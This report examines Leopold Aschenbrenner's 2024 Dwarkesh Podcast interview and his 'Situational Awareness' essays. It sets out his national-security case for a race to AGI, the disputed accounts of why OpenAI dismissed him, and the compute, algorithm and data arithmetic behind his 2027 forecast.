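# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview and the idea of a national-security race to AGI

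## The June 2024 interview and the essay series behind it

On 4 June 2024 Dwarkesh Patel published an interview of about four and a half hours with Leopold Aschenbrenner on the Dwarkesh Podcast. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his early twenties, that April. On the same day as the interview, he released *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays on which the conversation draws. In both he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the cognitive work of a skilled professional, could arrive by 2027. He expected much more capable systems to follow soon afterwards, and argued that the first state to have them could dominate the rest and that the US government would end up directing their development. If that is right, staying ahead of China should be the first aim of American AI policy. This report calls this view "race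 framing".

The two men probably recorded the conversation in late May, since Patel refers to the mid-May departure of two senior OpenAI researchers as news from the previous week.

### Host and guest

Patel moved to the United States from India when he was eight or nine, studied computer science, and made the podcast his job after college. By mid-2024 he had interviewed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

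Aschenbrenner grew up in Berlin. His mother came from East Germany and his father from the West, and they met shortly after the Wall fell. A great-grandmother who helped raise him had seen the firebombing of Dresden as a child, then lived under the East German dictatorship until she was almost sixty. He told Patel that this family history made such events feel more "visceral" to him. It may also help explain why he so often draws on the Cold War and the Manhattan Project to describe AI.

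He disliked his German school and left early. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, described him as a child prodigy who entered Columbia University at fifteen. He graduated in 2021, at nineteen, as valedictorian, an honour the faculty award to one of the students with the highest marks. He studied mathematics, statistics and economics, but best remembers the history classes and a course on war, peace and strategy. He also wrote a paper as a student on economic growth and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen admired it but advised him against graduate school. Aschenbrenner says he still does economics in some sense, because he spends his time extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and thinking about feedback loops and arms control, which is a fair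 description of how he wrote the essays.

Aschenbrenner joined the Future Fund in early 2022, after some research at Oxford and elsewhere. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the foundation, and its small staff expected to give away billions of dollars for work on biosecurity, AI and similar causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid revelations of fraud, and the foundation collapsed with it. Aschenbrenner says he knew nothing of the fraud.

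In 2023 he moved to OpenAI's new superalignment team. At the time, developers trained chatbots to behave mainly by having people rate a model's answers and training it to give answers like those they preferred. This method fails when a system's work is too complex for people to judge, such as a million lines of unfamiliar code, and the team's task was to find a replacement. OpenAI dismissed him less than a year after he joined over an alleged leak, an account he disputes.

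### The essays and their vocabulary

The title *Situational Awareness* borrows a military and business term for knowing one's surroundings well enough to plan. Aschenbrenner (2024) claimed that perhaps a few hundred people had such awareness about AI, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. He described his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". The gossip matters to anyone who reads the series as inside information. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned readers about the amount of speculation in the essays but valued them as a synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another.

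People use "AGI" loosely. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an essay in the legal and security publication Lawfare, defines it as technology that performs complex knowledge work at or above human level. In the first essay of his series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner defines it as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. His shorthand is a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents, exchanges messages with colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He chose AI research as the test job because the next step in his argument requires AI that can improve AI. That step doesn't depend on progress in robotics or on how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt the technology.

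Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner's later essay *IV. The Project* describes it more briefly as systems much smarter than humans.

A cluster is a very large group of AI chips that work together. Aschenbrenner estimated, partly from rumour, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips that cost about $500 million and drew about 10 megawatts. He expected a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, which would draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production.

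An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Aschenbrenner counts in OOMs because the gains multiply. If the computing power used for training grows by half an OOM a year and better algorithms add another half, "effective compute", the product of the two, grows tenfold each year (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, which is the basis of Aschenbrenner's fear of espionage.

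Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Aschenbrenner treats it as a technique that anyone can use, whatever their aims. He told Patel that the methods that would make American systems follow the Constitution would also let the Chinese Communist Party build systems loyal to the Party.

With these terms the series is quick to summarize. Part I extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", changes that release abilities a model already has, and arrives at AGI by 2027 as "strikingly plausible". In part II hundreds of millions of copies of such a system take over AI research, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and produce superintelligence. Part III has four sections, one for each challenge he sees along the way:

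- an industrial mobilization worth trillions of dollars, with American electricity production growing by tens of percent;
- the weak security of the laboratories, which he thinks are handing their key secrets to China;
- the unsolved but, in his view, solvable problem of controlling systems much smarter than people;
- the contest with China, in which superintelligence gives the winner a decisive economic and military advantage.

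In Part IV, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government AGI project, which he calls "The Project". In the short Part V, he asks what follows if he and his circle are right.

### What the conversation dwelt on

Patel published the episode with timestamps, so it is possible to measure how he and his guest spent their time.

| Subject | Starts at | Length |
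|---|---|---|
| Clusters and the path to AGI | 0:00:00 | 21 min |
| The return of great-power rivalry | 0:20:31 | 20 min |
| Espionage and the American lead | 0:40:26 | 28 min |
| Geopolitics, arms control, Taiwan | 1:08:20 | 23 min |
| State-led or private AI | 1:31:23 | 41 min |
| Columbia and early career | 2:12:23 | 18 min |
| OpenAI | 2:30:35 | 15 min |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 2:45:11 | 41 min |
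| Alignment | 3:25:58 | 15 min |
| Germany; Patel's own story | 3:41:26 | 27 min |
| The investment firm | 4:07:58 | 11 min |
| Lessons of the Second World War | 4:19:14 | 10 min |

The unbroken stretch on rivalry, espionage, geopolitics and state control runs from 20:31 to 2:12:23, which is about 112 minutes, or two-fifths of the interview. The segment on alignment takes about 15 minutes, though alignment also comes up during the geopolitical stretch. Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China mainly because it would allow a pause of some months, if one were needed, to make the systems safe. The interview still clearly emphasizes geopolitics, probably more than the essays do. In Aschenbrenner's PDF, the essays on China and on the government project fill 30 of the 165 pages, not counting the essay on laboratory security.

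Patel remarked during the interview that almost nobody he talked to thought about the geopolitical implications of AI. Near the end, he said this was the first episode in which he had discussed them, which he found odd because the subject now seemed obvious to him.

### A friendly setting and an interested guest

Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as "my friend". He said he had learned much of what he knew about AI from three people, of whom Aschenbrenner was the third and probably the most significant. They had known each other since college, and they met at dinners where the group worked out what Patel should ask his other guests. Aschenbrenner thanks Patel in the essays for "formative discussions". The two had therefore already developed many of these ideas in each other's company before the interview.

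A Future Fund grant of about $20,000 had supported Patel for about six months after college. Patel said on air that the grant tied Aschenbrenner to the podcast's history, but he did not say whether Aschenbrenner had any part in the decision to award it.

Aschenbrenner also had a commercial interest, which Patel announced in the first minute. He was launching an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm would bet on AGI and superintelligence arriving before the end of the decade, and he acknowledged that it would do poorly if the forecast failed. It later grew to about $45 billion and lost most of that in July 2026. He thought an investor could make perhaps a hundred times his money if markets came to price in AGI, and his announcement of *Situational Awareness*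 begins by complaining that "virtually nobody" was doing so. A firm with such bets gains if the forecast comes true, and can gain earlier if enough other investors start to believe it. This is a good reason to check the forecast against evidence from elsewhere, but a weak reason to doubt his sincerity, because he says he held similar views a year before, and someone who believed them would naturally invest accordingly.

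### Where Patel pressed him

Patel pressed Aschenbrenner despite their friendship, asking at 1:16:57 why the United States should not begin by trying to cooperate with China. Aschenbrenner answered that a mutual promise to slow down would be unstable when superintelligence was close, because a lead of three months might be decisive and each side would be tempted to break the promise. Patel objected that satellites can see data centres and a cruise missile can destroy one, so cheating might be easier to detect and punish than it is with nuclear weapons.

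Their longest dispute was over state control and lasts 41 minutes, starting at 1:31:23. Patel argued that America wants to win so that a top-down authoritarian system does not, and he saw little point in winning by putting the most important technology under a top-down government project. He said Donald Trump was the most likely president to command it in 2025, and he warned that nationalization is hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner replied that the alternative was a company chief executive with the power to overthrow the government. He said American checks and balances had held for two centuries, while the first real test of an AI laboratory's governance had gone badly when OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive in November 2023. By the end, Patel was "somewhat on the way there" to agreeing, on the condition that AI really did begin to automate the best researchers.

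Patel also pressed Aschenbrenner repeatedly on the speed of progress. From 2:45:11, he argued that the world has about a hundred times as many researchers as it did a century ago without a hundred times the progress, and asked why millions of artificial researchers should fare better. At 3:20:25, he compared forecasts based on effective compute to predicting the date of the moon landing from the supply of jet fuel. At 3:38:18, he asked why generals and national security advisers, who know little about alignment, would handle it with care. Aschenbrenner conceded, "They might not," but argued that companies racing one another would have even less room to be careful.

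Patel pressed less hard on the assumption that China will race. He asked why a party official would see a new model as anything more than a better office assistant, and Aschenbrenner answered that a few more leaps in capability would make both governments take notice. Although much of the conversation concerned Chinese intentions, it contained very little direct knowledge of them. Much later in the interview, Aschenbrenner admitted he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI and said the country's internal debate was impenetrable to him. Patel was planning a trip to China but had not yet gone.

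### Three claims

Aschenbrenner's case rests on three claims. The first is that AGI will arrive soon, most likely around 2027, though he gave that date large error bars and named several ways progress could stall. The second is that superintelligence will follow quickly and decide the balance of power. He thought a lead of a couple of years could be as decisive as the twenty or thirty years of technological advantage that Western forces had in the 1991 Gulf War. The third is that the state will take charge, in some form between defence contracts and outright nationalization. In *IV. The Project* he presented this last claim as a prediction, whether or not the outcome is desirable, and he told Patel that he had mixed feelings about it.

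Some of the three claims could be true even if others are false. AGI might arrive on schedule but spread too gradually to give any state a decisive lead. A government might also take control because its officials believe they are in a race, even if superintelligence is still far off.

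## Why OpenAI dismissed him: two accounts

When Aschenbrenner made these claims, he had recently lost his job at OpenAI, a leading AI laboratory. Woo and Palazzolo of the technology publication The Information first reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They cited a person with knowledge of the situation. It was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK added that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner gave his own version in the June interview, and most of what the public knows about the episode comes from him.

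### Aschenbrenner's account

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. He told Patel that a "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. He did not describe the incident.

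Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources (HR) gave him an official warning for sharing the memo. He says the HR officer told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and most of the staff signed a letter calling for his return. Aschenbrenner refused, despite pressure to sign. He thought the board had lost the employees' trust and should probably resign, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. He named Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike as the two most senior people who also refused.

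The following spring, a few months after a promotion, he had a conversation with a lawyer that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about his loyalty, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI also searched his files and messages and spoke to a couple of his colleagues, then dismissed him.

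The alleged leak was a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner spent a day on it a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he says staff did all the time. He had removed a reference to a future cluster, and outsiders could not open a link to internal slides. When he pressed OpenAI on what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that OpenAI had published a four-year planning horizon, running to mid-2027, when it announced the team.

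By his account, OpenAI also had two lesser complaints. It said he had been unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also disliked how he had engaged on policy, citing his conversations with outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project.

Aschenbrenner gave the memo a narrower role in his dismissal than some of the coverage did. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* put the memo first. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the memo was "a major reason", but he said the company had told him he was being fired over the document, rather than warned, because he had already been warned for sending the memo to the board.

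He also left without signing OpenAI's exit agreement. At the time, the company's exit papers tied departing employees' equity to a non-disclosure agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who quit in April 2024, gave up his equity to avoid being bound. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but conceded that the provision should never have been in its documents and said he had not known about it. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, left just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, so OpenAI was offering him equity he did not yet own. He put its value at close to $1 million and turned it down, telling Patel that "freedom is priceless".

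### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but that same week a spokesperson denied that the company had dismissed Aschenbrenner over the issues he had raised, NDTV reported. In July, OpenAI gave another statement to the New York Times, whose article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. She did not say what he had leaked. The public knows of the leaking charge from The Information's source and from Aschenbrenner himself.

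The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a company can dismiss an employee for a leak and still be punishing him more severely because of a previous warning. Bourgeois denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his departure, but her statement did not mention the warning. If HR did warn him for taking those concerns to the board, though, there is little difference between punishing him more severely because of the warning and punishing him for the concerns. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but also pointed out that the board exists to check whether the company is following its mission and needs this kind of information to do so.

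The remark about racism is harder to judge. OpenAI cannot legally exclude people from jobs because of their nationality, so an HR officer would have reason to worry about a memo that cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues. Nobody has published the memo, so it is impossible to tell whether it did.

| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 over an alleged leak | Agreed |
| He had raised concerns about security | Agreed |
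| The memo contributed to his dismissal | Disputed |
| OpenAI's security was as weak as he says | Disputed |
| The shared document contained nothing sensitive | Disputed |
| HR warned him and called his worry racist | His word alone |
| The lawyer asked about loyalty and the board crisis | His word alone |
| OpenAI objected to the line about AGI by 2027–2028 | His word alone |
| He declined equity worth close to $1 million | His word alone |

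### The security incident and the 2023 breach

The main news in the Times article was that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they kept the theft from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either. They thought a private person was responsible and knew of no link to another country's government.

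The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. The dates suggest that it was not the "major security incident" he described in the interview, though the Times report makes the two sound like the same event. Aschenbrenner said the incident came a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he was already an employee. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, less than a year after he joined, so he could hardly have been there when the hacker broke in. Bourgeois also told the Times that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before he arrived. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) omits her statement, so its readers have little reason to doubt that the two events were the same.

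Patel corrected a similar mistake. His transcript once had a link at the words "major security incident". He later added a footnote saying the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but did not identify the right one.

There were probably two events, the second of which OpenAI has not made public. Alternatively, Aschenbrenner may have heard about the early breach after he joined and misremembered the order of events, though he said specifically that the incident prompted him to go to the board. Either way, the Times article does not confirm this part of his story. It does support his more general complaint, since it shows that an outsider could read internal discussions of OpenAI's technology. It does not establish whether the Chinese state has stolen from American laboratories, which would require other evidence.

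OpenAI disputed that it had neglected security. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in it "years before ChatGPT". By July 2024 OpenAI had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

### The end of the superalignment team

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team published its first results in December 2023 in a paper on how humans might supervise systems smarter than themselves. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov were co-authors.

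Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. More researchers left over the summer. A list in Fortune (2024) that August included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had also worked on the December paper, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The list does not show why each of them left.

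Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep the 20% pledge. He thought reasonable people could disagree about how much computing power this research should get, but he objected because OpenAI had made the promise publicly and used it to recruit people. He said OpenAI had made it precisely because a new product would always seem more urgent than long-term safety work. He said managers similarly called security their first priority but declined to pay for basic measures. He did not say how much computing power the team received. Leike's complaint about priorities fits Aschenbrenner's account but does not include that figure either.

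### The alleged bidding war

Aschenbrenner made his most serious accusation against OpenAI while discussing investment from the Middle East with Patel. He said multiple people had told him that OpenAI's leaders had planned, some years before, to fund and sell AGI by getting the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against one another. He acknowledged that this was hearsay. He had not learned it while at the company and had not seen the memo.

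Better evidence appeared in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman. Landymore summarized its findings in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World*. In 2017 Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on ethics, proposed an international body for cooperation on AI safety to avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now the company's president, instead suggested playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps through a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the idea some months later, after employees threatened to quit.

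OpenAI called this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*. The company said that people had at most discussed, at a high level, frameworks that might encourage countries to cooperate. But The New Yorker had reviewed documents from the time and reported that the plan was real and popular with executives. The core of the story now looks sound, since those documents and two named former employees, Hedley and Clark, support it. How close OpenAI came to acting on the idea is still disputed.

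Aschenbrenner still read too much into the plan. He used the present tense when he told Patel he was surprised that OpenAI's leaders were "willing to sell AGI to the Chinese and Russian governments", but the company had abandoned the plan about six years before he joined.

### Aschenbrenner as a witness

The dismissal made Aschenbrenner more credible to people who already distrusted the AI labs, because he had worked on the problem he was warning about and had given up a large sum to talk. The timing also helped. In the same week as the interview, current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protections, and two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had recently argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. In *OpenAI #8*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the HR remark "totally absurd" and thought OpenAI was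 treating anything short of "blind loyalty" as a threat. He relied on Aschenbrenner's own account, so his agreement does not independently support it.

As a dismissed employee, Aschenbrenner has reasons to describe OpenAI unfavourably, but he made some concessions that count in his favour. He admitted that he had "ruffled some feathers" and was not always diplomatic, and he said OpenAI would have been within its rights to part with him over their disagreements.

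Aschenbrenner's testimony is useful evidence of how OpenAI handled security and dissent, but much weaker evidence for his forecast. He himself wrote the document containing the line about AGI by 2027–2028, which can look like a secret company timetable. OpenAI could object to outsiders seeing a planning assumption without believing it was correct.

The episode also provides no evidence about China's plans. Aschenbrenner's memo was about what a foreign government could steal, and he did not tell Patel that China had stolen anything from OpenAI. People inside the company did not necessarily know more about Beijing than outsiders. According to Landymore, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials from 2017 onward that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said, "I've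 heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded it was a sales pitch.

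## The argument for AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner built his published forecast from public estimates, some rumours about hardware, and arithmetic that a reader can check. It doesn't depend on anything secret he saw at OpenAI. He started from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He added up the gains he expected from bigger clusters, better algorithms and unhobbling, then estimated how capable the resulting models would be.

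### Bigger clusters

The computing power used to train the largest models had grown by about half an OOM a year for more than a decade. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner extended that trend to 2030. He counted chips in units of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies were buying in 2024.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
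|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Half an OOM a year means a tenfold increase every two years, which is the step from each row to the next. Power rises at the same rate because he assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Cost rises more slowly because he expects computing to get cheaper. Ten thousand times the computing power would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices, so his figure of $1 trillion requires computing power per dollar to grow about fivefold over eight years, or 22% a year. He assumed about 35%, which leaves some room for the cost of new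 power plants.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his best guess was that "true AGI" would take a cluster of about 10 GW. In the table, that cluster arrives in 2028. When Patel placed it in 2027, Aschenbrenner corrected him but said it might come early. AGI by 2027 therefore requires either faster construction than the trend or larger gains from the other two sources.

Companies will build on this scale only if they expect the clusters to pay for themselves. Aschenbrenner's example was Microsoft Office, which has about 300 million subscribers. If a third of them bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, Microsoft would take in 100 million × $100 × 12 = $120 billion a year. Patel thought that was a lot to ask of a third of subscribers. Aschenbrenner replied that $100 is worth only a few hours of an average office worker's time each month. The example shows that revenue could be large enough, but it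 doesn't show that customers would buy the add-on, and it leaves out Microsoft's costs.

He also relied on a real but short revenue trend. According to press reports, OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner assumed revenue would keep doubling every six months and suggested that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. At that rate, $2 billion in February 2024 would grow to $100 billion around the end of 2026.

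Patel also raised Mark Zuckerberg's view that an energy shortage would hold AI back. Aschenbrenner thought American natural gas could meet the demand. He calculated that a 100 GW cluster would need about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. In his view, slow permits and the technology companies' climate pledges were bigger obstacles than gas supply.

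### Better algorithms

In Aschenbrenner's count, better algorithms add another half an OOM a year, because they let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. His best long-run data came from image recognition, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a similar rate for language models. They started from a standard scaling law:

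L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, then fitted the formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

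Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, or 0.45 OOM, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure. Over four years, the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 2.9 OOMs, compared with his range of 1 to 3.

This is the best-supported part of the forecast, but the formula assumes steady exponential progress, so the fit is weak evidence that progress is steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later found that progress came mostly in rare jumps. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in computing power had contributed more than better algorithms. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the leading laboratories no longer published their methods, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

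Together, the two trends give one OOM of effective compute a year, or four OOMs in the four years after GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five by the end of 2027, within a range of three to six. The fifth OOM could come from a $100 billion cluster arriving early, which he thought plausible, or from starting the count in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a laboratory with five OOMs (100,000 times) more effective compute could train an equally capable model in about a minute.

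To turn this number into a forecast of abilities, *Situational Awareness* compares models to schoolchildren. GPT-2, from 2019, was like a preschooler, and GPT-4, with 4.5 to 6 OOMs more effective compute, was like a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size should therefore produce something like an expert with a doctorate. Test scores support the general direction. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to over 90% in 2024. But the forecast depends on the school analogy, because Aschenbrenner had no measurement of how much effective compute a model needs to do a researcher's job.

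### Unhobbling and test-time compute

Developers had already unhobbled their models in several ways. In an early OpenAI experiment, people liked the answers of a small model trained on human ratings as much as those of an untuned model more than 100 times larger. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped more on mathematics problems than a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that tools, supporting software and better training after the initial run raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of longer tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, all with the same base model.

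Aschenbrenner thought models needed three more changes of this kind to become "drop-in remote workers". They would have to absorb a company's documents and history as a new employee does, use a computer as a person does, and work on one problem for much longer.

The last of these depends on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a problem. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could reason usefully for a few hundred tokens, or about three minutes of human thought at that rate. Three million tokens would be 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. He called the gap an "overhang" because GPT-4 was already fairly intelligent token by token but got stuck long before it could use that many tokens.

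Going from 300 tokens to three million is an increase of 4 OOMs. To estimate how much this would help, *Situational Awareness* uses a 2021 experiment on the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, the longer thinking would be equivalent to a little over 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the interview, Aschenbrenner said 3.5 OOMs and credited a paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Applying this rate to professional work is a guess, because most of that work lacks the exact rules and clear winner of a board game.

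Patel asked why anyone should expect this to be easy, since developers could train a chatbot on internet text but have no comparable record of people thinking through a project for months. He added that few animals can reason deliberately and that the ability took a long time to evolve. Aschenbrenner answered that a model that already understands a subject needs to learn only a few more habits, such as making a plan and noticing its own mistakes. He compared this to a driver who runs on autopilot until a confusing junction forces him to concentrate. He thought developers could teach these habits with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked.

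This answer was mostly analogy. He didn't claim to know how long it would take, and gave a range of six months to three years. As a test, he suggested checking a year later whether a model could think coherently for a few thousand tokens. He thought AGI could arrive as early as 2025 if the overhang proved very easy to unlock, but he considered that unlikely.

### The data wall

Continued growth in effective compute depends on developers having enough text to train on, and the limit on that text is called the data wall. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, contained about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates, so developers were already close to using all the available text.

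Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how well this works. Up to four passes were almost as good as new text. Further passes helped until about the sixteenth, after which the benefit quickly disappeared. According to their formula, sixteen passes through a body of text are worth about the same as one pass through 10.5 times as much text. Their largest model had 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2024, so applying the result to those models is an extrapolation.

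Aschenbrenner told Patel that training on the same text repeatedly might stretch the data about tenfold. Developers get the best results when they increase the size of the model and the amount of text together, so ten times the text supports about 100 times the computing power. He concluded that existing text could take developers at most 2 OOMs beyond GPT-4. At one OOM a year from 2022, they would reach that limit in 2024.

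He therefore saw the data wall as a main threat to his forecast, which required five OOMs. He said there was "a real scenario where we stagnate", and wrote that language models might then matter about as much as the internet without ever becoming AGI. He expected to know by 2025 or 2026 whether the labs were getting past the data wall.

Aschenbrenner hoped that models could learn more from less text. A model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, thinks, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. AlphaGo was a precedent, because it first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He also cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who didn't expect a shortage of data to stop progress. Aschenbrenner couldn't give the evidence behind the laboratories' optimism because they were keeping their results secret.

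Patel replied that the models' need for so much text might mean developers were taking the wrong approach. He also asked whether humanity happened to have enough text to train a model that could then teach itself. Aschenbrenner conceded that with a thousandth of the data, models would have stopped improving barely above GPT-2's level, and that even a tenth would have made him less confident.

The proposed ways to get past the data wall and to have models do months of thinking both depend on reinforcement learning working well for language models. If it had failed, the forecast would have lost two of its supports. Kannegieter was among the writers who soon questioned the 2027 date in print.

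Aschenbrenner was himself unsure how many orders of magnitude more effective compute AGI would require. He expected about ten in the 2020s, then much slower growth once companies could no longer multiply their spending and had found the easier improvements in chips and algorithms. On this view, AGI is most likely to arrive during the rapid growth, and if it doesn't, it could be a long way off.

### From AGI to superintelligence

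In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion." In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner applied this idea to AI research and calculated how many artificial researchers a laboratory could run.

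Aschenbrenner assumed tens of millions of chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match the output of roughly 170 million people thinking day and night. He rounded this to 200 million, then halved it to leave chips free for experiments.

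The figure of 100 million researchers depends on more capable models costing no more per token. Patel calculated that an hour of human-equivalent output from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, cost about ten cents, but that a model trained on a 10 GW cluster might cost a thousand times more, or about $100 an hour. Aschenbrenner replied that the much weaker GPT-3 had cost more per token at its launch than GPT-4 did by the time of the interview. This was evidence for his assumption, though from only one pair of models. He added that a tenfold price increase would still leave ten million researchers. Patel's thousandfold increase would leave 100,000, still far more than any laboratory employed.

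A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers, so 100 million automated researchers would be several hundred thousand times as many. Aschenbrenner assumed that they would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is five orders of magnitude, so in one year they would make a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AGI.

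He also described a slower version, in which an automated engineer with some blind spots speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems do more than 90% of the work and progress triples. Full automation and the tenfold speed-up follow in 2028 or 2029.

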